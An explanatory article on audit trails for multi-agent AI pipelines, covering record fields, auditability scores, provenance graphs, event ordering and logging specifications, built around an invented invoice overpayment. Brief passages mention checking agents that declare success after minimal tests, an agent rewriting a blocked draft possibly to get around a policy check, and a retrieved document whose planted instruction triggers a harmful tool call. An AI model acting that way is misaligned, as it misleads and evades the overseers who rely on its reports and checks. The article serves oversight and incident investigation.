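# Audit logging of interactions between AI agents: what to record and how it supports incident reconstruction

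## What an audit trail of agent-to-agent exchanges is

An audit trail of agent-to-agent exchanges is a durable, protected record from which a third party can establish what a group of AI agents did while passing work to one another, and under whose authority. The term comes from computer security. According to the *audit trail* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the record must hold enough for someone to reconstruct and examine the events around a security-relevant transaction, from its start to its result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies the term to AI and adds two requirements. The record should be tamper-evident, which makes any later change detectable but does not prevent it. It should also link technical events, such as a switch to a new model version,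 to the people who approved them.

Groups of agents need an audit trail because a failure can start in one agent and appear in another, and the trail is often the only record that connects the two.

### Agents, pipelines and handoffs

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a request to search the web, query a database or send a payment. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to generate its next step. A transcript is the full text of one agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, written reasoning.

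A pipeline is a system in which several agents pass work to one another to complete a task. Many pipelines have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task and gives the parts to others. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that reads a user's question, makes a plan and starts several subagents that search in parallel. After they report back, a separate agent matches the claims in the finished text to their sources. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a pipeline for mines in which a dispatcher asks a question in plain language. The orchestrator, which contains no mining analytics, sends parts of the question to specialist agents and combines their answers. Some pipelines have no central agent. In an example from *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026), agents pass a support ticket among themselves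 according to expertise and availability.

A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, a result or authority to another, and information is easily lost in the process. Sometimes designers intend the loss. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer-support agent leaves an order lookup to a second agent, which reads more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. This keeps the support agent focused on the customer's problem, but it never sees the rest of the history. The same guide compares a series of handoffs to a game of telephone, in which each retelling degrades the message.

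Instructions can also go wrong when an orchestrator passes them to subagents. Anthropic's research orchestrator at first gave its subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Read alone, each transcript would show a competent search. The fault was in the wording of the handoff, and a reader would have to compare the runs to see it.

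### An invoice for 48,000 euros

An invented example shows how one agent's error can affect the agents after it. A company receives an invoice for 48,000 euros, and a reader agent extracts the amount correctly. A converter agent then uses an outdated exchange rate of 1.02 dollars to the euro and reports $48,960. A checker agent approves this figure because it is below the company's $50,000 limit, and a payer agent pays the invoice.

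At the current rate of 1.10, the sum was $52,800, which is $2,800 over the limit. The company had also run a second converter on the same invoice for comparison. It had returned $52,800, but nothing acted on the difference.

The error entered this pipeline at the second step and caused damage at the fourth, although no one attacked the pipeline and no part of it crashed. A check between those steps was supposed to stop the error, but the invoice checker correctly applied its rule to a wrong number. Checking agents are also known to fail in another way, by running only a test or two and declaring success when they pass. Anthropic calls this the most significant failure of the checking-agent pattern.

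The second converter's different result was a warning, and it existed before the money moved. Operators who run agents in parallel can track the disagreement rate, which is the share of cases in which agents given the same question return different answers. This measure would have missed the error if both converters had used the old table, because they would have agreed on $48,960. Errors are correlated when agents make them on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and no comparison between those agents reveals them.

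### Logs, traces, monitoring and audit trails

The company in this story might have kept plenty of records and still have had no audit trail. Four things go by similar names.

| | Who reads it | What for | What it must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging log | The developer of one component | To find a bug | The days or weeks until someone fixes the bug |
| Trace | Engineers who look after the whole pipeline | To follow one task through many components | The passage from one agent or tool to the next, with its links intact |
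| Live monitoring | An operator on duty, or a program that can block an action | To step in while the task is running | The short time in which stepping in is still possible |
| Audit trail | An auditor, a regulator, a court or a business partner | To settle afterwards what happened and who answers for it | Years of storage, and an operator or intruder with a reason to alter it |

**Debugging logs.** The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running software, describes a log as a timestamped message from a component. A log need not belong to any particular request, and it usually lacks context such as where a call came from. The converter's log might therefore show that a conversion succeeded but not which invoice it was for. Logs are also kept only briefly. dc-tec's *Log retention and access control*, a guide for the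 password-and-key store OpenBao, suggests keeping operational logs for 14 to 30 days and records of completed requests for 24 to 72 hours. It leaves the archive of audit records to the organisation's own policy. If the company's accountants found the overspend at the end of the year, logs kept on that schedule would already have been deleted.

A trace consists of the linked records of one task as it passes through agents and tools. Each unit of work is a span, with a name, times and other details. The spans form a tree under a root span that represents the whole request. An engineer can use the trace to see, for example, that a payment followed a check and that the check followed a conversion.

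Operators routinely discard most traces. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a sample of 1% or less can represent high-volume traffic very accurately, which is enough to measure how fast a service runs. But if one payment is disputed, a random 1% sample leaves a 99% chance that no trace of it exists. Operators can instead decide which traces to keep after a task has finished, and keep every one that contains an error. This would not have preserved the trace of the invoice run, because every step appeared to succeed. The same page makes an exception where regulation forbids dropping data, and an audit trail belongs under that exception. According to the documentation of ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for enterprise software, audit logs should have long retention and guaranteed completeness. It recommends storage that accepts each record once and does not allow rewriting.

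**Live monitoring.** Some live monitoring tracks totals, such as an error rate. Anthropic monitors the decision patterns of its research agents without looking at the contents of individual conversations, which protects users but does little to show what one agent told another on a given day. Other monitoring checks single actions and can block them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits are needed even when blocking works well, because someone still has to explain a blocked action, an allowed action still needs a trace, and investigators still need to know where a human override came from. The paper adds that a blocking program is well placed to write the audit record if it inspects every action before the action runs. The invoice checker was also a live control, and once it had let the payment through, only a record could help investigators work out what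 had happened.

An audit trail differs from ordinary monitoring logs mainly in who has to believe it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) observes that current tools for monitoring agents assume that logs can be changed and that the same party writes and reads them. This works when everyone involved wants the bug fixed, but not when the operator has something to hide or an intruder controls the operator's machine. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent at one company delegates a task to an agent at another, harm follows, and the companies disagree about whether anyone authorised the action. Neither company has much reason to accept the other's database as proof.

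*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing systems, found no mention of tamper-evidence or signing in the system descriptions it compared. It concluded that a trace without these protections is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. For the same reason, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, keeps the store of records logically separate from the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but cannot by itself give an outsider evidence the operator cannot later disown.

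An audit trail also differs from a tool history in what it contains. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which company policy permitted the sending. Such a history can give a developer everything they need and still be useless to the person whose account changed. The mining orchestrator is a borderline case. Each of its answers cites the trace of agent calls behind it, and its designers call the result an auditable decision record. The citation shows the dispatcher which agents contributed, but whether it would settle a dispute depends on who can edit the trace.

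### Why agent pipelines are harder to reconstruct

A strong way to investigate an ordinary software failure is to give the same input to the same version of the program and watch it fail again. Nearly every part of this method is less reliable with agents.

Language models usually choose their words with an element of chance, so the same input can give different outputs. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, lists this non-repeatability as an obstacle to traceability and compliance auditing. Anthropic ran into the problem when users complained that its research agents missed obvious information. Until its engineers added full tracing, they could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or met broken tools. Investigators can still test what caused an outcome by replay, which means running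 a recorded task again from a chosen step, with or without a change. But one successful replay proves little, because the original might also have succeeded on another try.

Messages between agents are often free text. A conventional program passes a number in a labelled field, and another program can check that the field is present. An agent may write that the amount comes to about $49,000 and is within the limit, but leave out the exchange rate. Designers can reduce this problem. The mining orchestrator, for example, calls its specialists through typed requests with a fixed schema. Free text also mixes data with instructions. In another scenario from Bindschaedler and colleagues, a retrieved document contains a malicious instruction, which passes through several reasoning steps before it triggers a harmful tool call. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), on the security of an open-source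 AI assistant, adds that such an attack is hard to tell apart afterwards from an agent's own harmful mistake unless traces of its decisions survive. Investigators want provenance, the recorded relations between an output and the inputs, steps and agents that produced it. Ordinary traces hold little of it. Nian and colleagues note that these traces list what each step did but leave the reader to infer what it relied on.

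Agents pass authority to one another along a chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents departed from the request. Conventional logs, with entries such as "payment executed", do not link the purchase to what the user wanted or approved. Permissions also change during a run as agents involve more agents or ask a human for more authority, so a list of permissions from the start of the task may be wrong by the end.

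Models and data can change while their names stay the same. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that puts an assistant into service and, months later, receives a complaint from a customer to whom the assistant had recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank then has to search experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads to find out which model version, prompt template and settings served that customer, and who had approved them. Even a precise date may not identify the system a customer used. Anthropic, for example, shifts traffic to a new version of its research system gradually while the old one keeps running, so two users on the same afternoon can get different versions. Anthropic's engineering page also lists a postmortem of three bugs that intermittently degraded responses from its Claude models. A log that recorded only the model's name would look the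 same for a good response and a degraded one. Ojewale and colleagues would put version numbers on prompts, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety rules as well as on models, and the exchange-rate table should have one too.

In Anthropic's experience, small changes to a lead agent can unpredictably alter how its subagents behave, so the subagent that misbehaved may be one that nobody had changed.

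### The three questions of an audit

Nian and colleagues begin with the example of an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An investigator then needs to establish what happened, whether the system complied with the rules, and who or what was responsible. The paper distinguishes three similar terms. Accountability is the goal, which is to be able to judge compliance and assign responsibility. Auditing is reconstructing events from evidence. Auditability is the property of a system that makes auditing possible, and the paper sets formal conditions for it. Operators have to build auditability in beforehand, because investigators cannot recover details that the system never captured.

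To understand what happened with the invoice, an investigator needs more than the list of four steps. They also have to learn that the converter used a rate of 1.02, that the table was out of date then, and that another converter had produced a different figure before the payment went out.

The payment complied if the rule limits the figure that reaches the checker, but exceeded the limit by $2,800 if the rule covers what the company actually spends. A constraint result is the recorded outcome of checking an action against a rule, with the rule's version and the values checked. It would be enough to show whether the figure that reached the checker was within the limit. Checking the company's actual spending also requires the exchange rate and its date.

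Responsibility is the hardest of the three to determine. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure, and the obvious candidate here is the converter, at the second step. If its instructions told it to fetch the current rate and it used a stored one, the converter is at fault. If another team maintained the table, the converter may have done what its designers intended, but with bad data. Whoever decided to run a second converter without connecting its answer to anything that could stop a payment may also share responsibility.

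## What a record must contain before an audit question can be answered

An auditor investigating the invoice payment has to produce a finding that other people can check. Nian and colleagues write such a finding as a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the supporting record from alteration. For the invoice, a full verdict might be that the payer agent sent the money after one automated check and no human approval, that the payment breached a $50,000 spending limit, that this happened because the team in charge of exchange rates had left an old table in place, and that the supporting log entries are signed.

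Each part of the verdict puts its own condition on the record.

| Part of the verdict | Condition on the record | How the invoice record could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability: relevant actions appear in enough detail to reconstruct them | The payment has an entry, but the entry lacks the amount |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage: the phases around an action appear too, such as retries, approvals and handoffs | The checker refused the invoice once and approved it on a second try, and only the approval appears |
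| Compliance | Policy checkability: the record holds everything needed to test the rule | The version of the exchange-rate table is missing |
| Responsibility | Responsibility attribution: a reader can follow the action back to whoever started the task | The payer's entry does not name the agent that passed it the approval |
| Integrity | Evidence integrity: a reader can detect later changes | An administrator could edit the converter's entry after the complaint |

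Any of these conditions can fail while the others appear to hold, but they depend on one another. Nobody can check a rule against actions missing from the record, and a record that its owner can edit puts the other four conditions in doubt. Nian and colleagues considered whether the list needs a sixth condition. They count timeliness as part of policy checkability, and they treat privacy as a limit on how operators collect evidence. They have no formal proof that five conditions are enough, and they say agents with physical bodies might need more.

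### Scoring a record

The paper models a run as a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, such as an approval or a caller. A log entry records part of one or more steps. An auditor can combine all the entries about a step, so an amount missing from the payer's entry is still recoverable if the bank tool's entry contains it.

*Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. The invoice run had five actions: one reading, two conversions, one check and one payment. A log without the second conversion covers four of the five, or 80%. *Record fidelity* is the average share of necessary fields present for each recorded action. Suppose every action needs four fields. If the reading and the check have all four, while the remaining conversion and the payment have two each, fidelity is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4, or 75%. The two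 scores detect different faults. For example, a log that lists the name of every tool call, without arguments or results, has 100% coverage and a fidelity near zero.

Two separate scores measure how much context a log preserves. In the paper's example of an agent that emails customer data, suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, the agent rewrote it and a human approved the new version. If the log showed only the database query and the final email, an auditor could not tell whether the email was routine or a way around the block. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of phases that the log reveals. Here it is two out of five, or 40%, because the blocked attempt, the rewrite and the approval are missing. *Gap burden* is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. It is needed because a log with 90% phase coverage could be missing a phase of one step or of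 a thousand.

Two measures show how well a log lets an auditor trace responsibility. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions whose whole chain is in the log, from the component that carried out the action back to the person who began the task. *Chain depth* is the average number of links an auditor can follow back before the first gap. Suppose two actions each have a chain of tool, agent B, agent A and user. If the log contains the full chain for one action but only the tool and the user for the other, completeness is 50% and depth is (4 + 1) / 2, or 2.5. The user's name doesn't add to the depth of the broken chain because the auditor cannot connect it to the tool.

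*Policy decidability* is the share of rules for which the record shows either compliance or violation. Integrity has a four-level scale, from no protection to digital signatures.

A run counts as auditable if every score except chain depth meets a threshold that suits the deployment, so the same log could be enough for a restaurant-booking service but not for a bank. Chain depth helps describe the quality of an audit but does not determine whether one is possible. Nian and colleagues do not say where to set the thresholds. They also have not measured all five conditions together on one deployed system, so nobody yet knows what scores a working pipeline would get.

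### One missing field can make a rule undecidable

An auditor who tests a rule against a record may find compliance, find a violation, or be unable to decide because the record lacks something the test needs. Nian and colleagues consider only structural rules, which a program can check mechanically, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. Their Proposition 1 states that compliance with a rule is undecidable from the record if the rule needs a field that no entry about any relevant step contains.

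The proof starts with the set of all fields that the record preserves about the steps that bear on the rule. The test can return "complied" or "violated" only if this set includes every field the rule needs. If a needed field appears in no entry, the test can return neither answer, however many entries the record contains.

The invoice shows the effect. Suppose the company has three rules:

- The figure that reaches the checker must not exceed $50,000.
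- An approval must come before every payment.
- The company must not spend more than $50,000 on one invoice at the current exchange rate.

If the version of the exchange-rate table is removed from the log format, an auditor can no longer tell whether the payment obeyed the spending rule. The log contains two conversions of the same invoice, one at 1.02 and one at 1.10, but doesn't show which rate was current. The payment complied at 1.02 and broke the limit at 1.10. The auditor can still confirm that the run obeyed the rules on the checker's figure and on approvals, because the log shows a figure of $48,960 at the checker and an approval before the payment. Policy decidability falls from 100% to 67%.

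More logging of the same kind would not help. Adding timings, token counts and costs for every call would not supply the missing version, and running a third converter would only give the auditor another rate without one.

Nian and colleagues do not claim this is a deep result, and in practice the hard part is working out which fields a rule needs. A 1,000-euro invoice would be far below the limit at either rate, so an auditor could clear it without knowing the table's version. But the 48,000-euro invoice reaches the limit at a rate of about 1.042, which lies between the two rates in the log.

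The proposition also concerns only what can be answered from the record itself. An auditor could look up that day's exchange rate elsewhere to check whether the spending rule was followed. This works for data that outsiders publish, which doesn't include the history of the company's prompts or safety rules.

Even a full set of fields does not guarantee a verdict, because many rules are not structural. For example, whether an email disclosed something that could identify a customer depends on what its words mean and what its reader already knows. Nian and colleagues leave open which rules of this kind a program could decide from a record.

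### Provenance as a typed graph

Even complete entries do not show how one entry relates to another. A provenance graph records these relations as arrows between points, which represent things and events. In a typed graph, every point and arrow has a declared kind, so a program can search for every payment derived from a given rate table, for example.

The common starting point is *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its three basic types are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, so in PROV the word covers people and organisations as well as software. In the invoice run, the conversion is an activity that used the invoice amount and the rate table and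 generated the figure of $48,960. PROV also has a relation for delegation, in which one agent acts on behalf of a second agent, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

In PROV, a chain of use and production is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, because the thing used must also have affected the thing produced. For example, if an artist mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas, the activity of painting used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from the paint. PROV does not specify how to establish that the thing used affected the thing produced.

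PROV has no specific types for prompts or calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Its test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings, a routine scores them, and a language model picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, sometimes over thousands of layers, so one wrong choice can spoil what follows. With the resulting provenance graph, an engineer can trace a bad layer back through decisions, prompts and sensor data, or list everything downstream of a bad decision.

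The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The first implementation also stored only an identifier and a name for each agent, although the format can record model and tool versions. By Proposition 1, if a graph omits those versions, every rule about them is undecidable, however well the graph connects the steps.

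*From Agent Traces to Trust* extends the vocabulary to nine relations. It takes "use", "generate" and "derive" unchanged from PROV. "Depend on", "trigger", "update" and "invalidate" are stricter versions of PROV relations. "Support" and "contradict" have no counterpart in PROV because they compare the content of two artefacts, while PROV describes only how artefacts came about.

### Influence and support

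An input can change an agent's decision (influence) without giving a good reason for it (support). The survey gives each relation a separate test.

Suppose the invoice contains the line "preferred supplier, please pay promptly", and the checker approves it. The program around the checker passed it that line, so the checker *used* the line, and an investigator can establish this from the log alone. To find out whether the approval *depended on* the line, the investigator has to remove the line and replay the check several times. If the checker now tends to refuse, the line influenced the decision. It still did not *support* the decision, because a supplier's preferred status has no bearing on whether an amount is below $50,000. To test for support, a third party disregards what the agent did, reads both texts, and asks whether one of them, taken as true, gives good reason to accept the other.

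Evidence can also support a conclusion without influencing any agent. The second converter's figure of $52,800 was good evidence that the payment would break the limit, and it contradicted the figure of $48,960, but no agent used it. Derivation also differs from support, because a summary that misstates a document derives from that document but is not supported by it.

The support test assumes the source is true, so even a false statement can support a conclusion. The figure of $48,960, though wrong, supported the claim that the invoice was within the limit. When investigators find the current rate table, they can add an arrow that marks the claim as invalid and leave the older arrows in place. The graph then shows both why the payment was made and that the reason was later found to be wrong. An auditor needs the influence arrows to trace how the error reached the payment, and the support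 arrows to judge whether the checker's approval was reasonable given what it had received.

Some of these arrows are more reliable than others. A program can log use and generation directly, but establishing dependence usually requires replay or another experiment. A person or a model has to judge support, and two judges will agree reliably only if they decide in advance how strong a reason must be. The survey ranks an agent's reports about itself as the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it did not use. Written reasoning has the same weakness. A claim that an agent was responsible for an outcome is a claim about dependence, so investigators always have to infer it. The log can show that the converter sent a figure, but not that the payment would have stopped if the figure had been different.

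### Putting events in order

To trace influence, an investigator has to know which events came first, but agents on different machines have different clocks. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, therefore treats each timestamp as an interval. If every clock may be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, an approval stamped 120 milliseconds past the second happened between 70 and 170, and a payment stamped 180 happened between 130 and 230. These intervals overlap, so the investigator cannot tell from them which event came first. Clock error can also make a policy check appear to come after the action that depended on it, so that a correct run looks like a violation.

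Events can be ordered without clocks. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) defined a "happened before" relation between events by three conditions. Events within one process keep the order in which they occurred. Sending a message happened before receiving it. If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, which means neither could have affected the other.

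The difference matters when two messages cross. Suppose the company changes its pipeline so that the checker can withdraw an approval. The checker approves the invoice, then compares the two converters' figures and sends the payer a hold. Meanwhile the payer pays and sends back a report.

| Event | Clock time | Lamport number | Vector clock (checker, payer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker sends approval | 10:00:01.0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
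| Payer receives approval | 10:00:01.3 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Checker sends hold | 10:00:04.2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Payer pays and sends report | 10:00:04.4 | 3 | (1, 2) |
| Payer receives hold | 10:00:04.7 | 4 | (2, 3) |
| Checker receives report | 10:00:04.8 | 4 | (3, 2) |

No chain of messages leads from the sending of the hold to the payment, so the payer had no information about the hold when it paid. The two events are concurrent, and would be even if both clocks were perfect. Sorting the records by timestamp puts the payment 0.2 seconds after the hold, which makes it look as if the payer ignored an instruction.

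The Lamport numbers come from a counter in each process. A process raises its counter between events and attaches the current number to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it makes sure its counter is higher than the attached number. A cause therefore always has a lower number than its effect, but an event with a lower number did not necessarily cause a later-numbered one. For example, the hold has the number 2 and the payment has 3, although neither affected the other. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that answer to different people or organisations, attaches Lamport numbers to its consequential messages to give auditors a single order of events. Lamport noted that such an order is partly arbitrary, because it has to place concurrent events before or after each other.

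A vector clock removes the ambiguity by keeping one count for each agent. In the table, each event's pair gives the number of checker events and payer events in its past, counting the event itself. One event happened before another exactly when none of its counts is higher and at least one is lower. The hold (2, 0) has the higher checker count and the payment (1, 2) has the higher payer count, so they are concurrent. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) confirms that vector clocks recover the happened-before relation exactly, but only for the events a system observes.

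In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, Bollig (2026) builds vector clocks into a framework for language-model agents. In one example, an agent may merge a change into a program once the required tests have passed. A later test has already failed, but the agent decides before the message about the failure arrives. A monitor that sorted events by sending time would treat the failure as known and block the merge. Bollig's rule permits the merge because it depends only on information that has reached the merging agent. An auditor might still fault the designers for allowing a merge while further tests were running, but that is a different finding from one that the agent ignored a failed test.

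In ordinary traces, each span records the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. If the payment's span lists the check as its parent, the auditor knows that the check started first, whatever the clocks show. But each span has only one parent, so a check that compares two conversions needs further references to record both inputs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a gateway that gives each event a sequence number and a reference to an earlier event. The references matter more than the numbers here because, as Lamport showed, messages can reach a central point in a different order from the one in which their senders acted.

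None of these methods can order two events correctly if the link between them was not recorded. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request. The system may place the friend's request first because it has no record of the call. The same problem can occur when one agent writes to a shared file and another reads it, but nobody logs the read. Even when the order is certain, it shows only that one event could have influenced another, and replay is needed to determine whether it did.

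### Missing entries and joint responsibility

Calculating any of the coverage scores requires knowing what happened. Researchers who stage a test run can count its five actions and compare them with the log, but an auditor after an incident may have only the log. If the log contains no human approval, nobody may have approved the payment, or a manager may have approved it in a chat window outside the pipeline. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their phase score cannot by itself distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that nobody recorded, and leave this as an open measurement problem.

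Showing that a step did not happen may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase. If one entry opens the approval phase and another closes it with no approval given, the log records the absence. An opening marker without a closing one is ambiguous, since the agent may have crashed or may only be slow. Lamport noted that, without physical time, nobody can distinguish a process that has failed from one that has paused. Sequence numbers reveal losses in the middle of a log, as when entry 43 follows entry 41, but not actions that never received a number or entries missing from the end. In a provenance graph, a missing arrow between two steps means that nobody has established a dependency, though one may still exist.

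Joint responsibility is a harder problem, because even a perfect record might not resolve it. The overspend on the invoice required an old rate table, a checker that did not ask for the rate's date, and a second converter whose answer could not stop a payment. If the company had fixed any one of these, the payment would not have gone through as it did. Replay would show that the outcome depended on all three, but not how to divide responsibility among them.

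For such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain of responsibility with a subgraph of the components that influenced one another. An auditor who recovered this subgraph would know which components took part but not how much each contributed, and the paper gives no formula for scoring a partial recovery. PROV's delegation relation also leaves some responsibility with the agent that delegated the work, but does not specify how much. *From Agent Traces to Trust* considers separate relations for responsibility and authorisation but leaves both as open candidates, because the work it surveys expresses them only indirectly.

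The evidence may also be split among several owners. If one company owned the converter and another owned the payer, each would hold part of the trace. Nian and colleagues also leave open how the two companies could reach a joint verdict without either seeing the whole record.

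## The fields that current logging specifications ask for

When different companies own the converter and the payer, they can combine their evidence only if each can read the other's records. Several groups have proposed common formats for this. As of late 2026, none of the formats for recording what agents do is a finished standard, and each lacks fields for some of the information an investigator of the invoice would need.

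### The specifications and their status

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are the most detailed published set of names for data about calls to models, agents and tools. For example, they specify that every program should store the name of the requested model under the same label. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions into their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry still gives them the status "Development", so the names can change.

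Some field names have already changed. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in five successive releases, one of which replaced the label `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, programs built for the older releases should keep using the old names unless their operator chooses the new ones. An auditor searching a year of records may therefore have to look for both old and new names.

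Two other proposals are Internet-Drafts, documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Anyone can submit one, and it lapses after six months unless renewed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete record format for agents. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif wants it to become a standard, but so far it is one person's proposal. Sharif thanks developers who built production software on the first version and reported what it lacked, so the format has had some use.

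The architecture draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz dates from May 2026, and its stated expiry date, 19 November, has passed. They intended it to be informational rather than a standard, and they call the field names in their examples placeholders. The draft is most useful on authority, which the other specifications cover in little detail.

### Passing a trace identifier between agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for requests from an agent to a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is one for messages between agents. Both affect whether the receiving system can identify the task a message belongs to, although neither is a logging format.

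Both rely on Trace Context, a W3C standard. Its main field, `traceparent`, is a string with four parts: a format version, an identifier for the whole trace, an identifier for the span that made the call, and a flag that shows whether the caller is keeping the trace. The receiver copies the trace identifier into its own records and records the caller's span as the parent of its own.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, reserves a place for `traceparent` and two related fields in the metadata of each request. The fields are optional, but a sender that includes them must use the W3C format. In the proposal behind this rule, Model Context Protocol contributors warned that traces would break if some programs wrote `traceparent` and others added a prefix. With the name fixed, a single trace should follow a tool call from the user's application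 to the tool's server and on to whatever that server calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A2A recommends that agents on both sides take part in tracing and pass the trace identifier in their web request headers. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* also recommends, but does not require, that both sides log the task, the session and the trace context. An agent that receives a task through A2A and then calls a tool through MCP has to copy the identifier from a header into the request's metadata. If it does not, the tool's records begin a new trace, and an investigator has to match the two by time or by amount.

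The identifier matters more in the July version of MCP, which is stateless. Each request has to contain everything the server needs to handle it, and one connection may carry requests from unrelated tasks, so an investigator can't assume that requests on the same connection belong together. The maintainers also deprecated MCP's own logging feature. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, it still works, but new software should use OpenTelemetry or the program's ordinary error output. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a minimum of 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it.

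A shared identifier shows that records belong to the same task, but not who acted or with what permission. In MCP, clients and servers report their own names and versions, and the protocol does not verify them. A2A messages contain no identity, because authentication happens in the web request that carries them. A company that archived only the message bodies could not reliably identify who sent them.

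Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that Trace Context needs additions for identity, delegation and permissions. A proposal from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, would use `baggage`, one of the two related fields, to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional addition to A2A that lets an agent return a list of its steps, each a tool call or a call to another agent. If the called agent also supports it, its steps are nested in the caller's list. Otherwise the caller sees only the request and the answer, because A2A agents do not normally share their tools or memory.

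Companies may also have reason not to share a full chain, because it reveals every earlier participant in the task and the rough size of the workflow. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless code when it leaves the company and keeping the key to the code inside. An investigator would then need both companies' cooperation to follow the chain from one to the other.

### One list of fields

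The table combines the fields an investigator needs with the nearest equivalent in the specifications.

| What to record | Why | Nearest existing field |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver of each handoff | To find where a wrong value entered and who received it | Sharif requires an agent identifier on every record, and the receiver's on every delegation |
| Delegation chain back to a person | To check under whose authority an agent acted | Kühlewind and Birkholz show the chain and an "on behalf of" field |
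| Message content, or its hash and the place where the content is | To compare what one agent sent with what the next one did | OpenTelemetry has message fields that an operator must switch on |
| Exact model version | To find every run that a faulty model affected | OpenTelemetry separates the model requested from the model that answered |
| Prompt and settings | To find a changed instruction and to set up a replay | OpenTelemetry has fields for instructions, temperature and seed |
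| Version of every dataset, retrieved document and memory item | To see what the agent read, which may differ from what the source contains now | OpenTelemetry has an identifier for the data source, without a version |
| Tool arguments and results | To establish what the agent did outside the pipeline | Sharif requires a hash of each |
| Constraint results | To see whether a check ran, and on which values | Sharif has an optional policy reference and reasons for refusals |
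| Outcome and number of attempts | To tell a clean success from one that followed several refusals | Sharif has five outcomes but no attempt number |
| Overrides | To identify who let a blocked action through | Sharif has a field for human overrides |

The specifications disagree most about whether to record message content. OpenTelemetry lets an operator record full messages but leaves this off by default, with a warning that the messages probably contain personal data. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and uses hashes in their place. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a different one. An operator who also wants the text has to keep it in a separate, access-controlled store and link it to the record.

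An investigator who already has a candidate text can use a hash to confirm that an agent received exactly that text. But the hash can't be read or searched, and it doesn't show how similar a non-matching text is to the original. If the separate store deletes its contents after a month, the remaining hashes are of little use for working out what went wrong. Hashes also protect short, predictable values poorly. Anyone who knows the other parameters of a payment could hash every plausible amount until one matched, unless the operator had added a secret value before hashing.

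In Sharif's own worked example, an agent transfers 500 pounds and the trail has six records. They show that a sanctions check came back clear, that an approval followed under version 3.2 of a payment policy, and that the transfer succeeded. The transfer's parameters appear only as a hash, but the amount is still readable because the example also enters it in the approval's field for estimated cost. An investigator could not tell from these records what limit the policy set.

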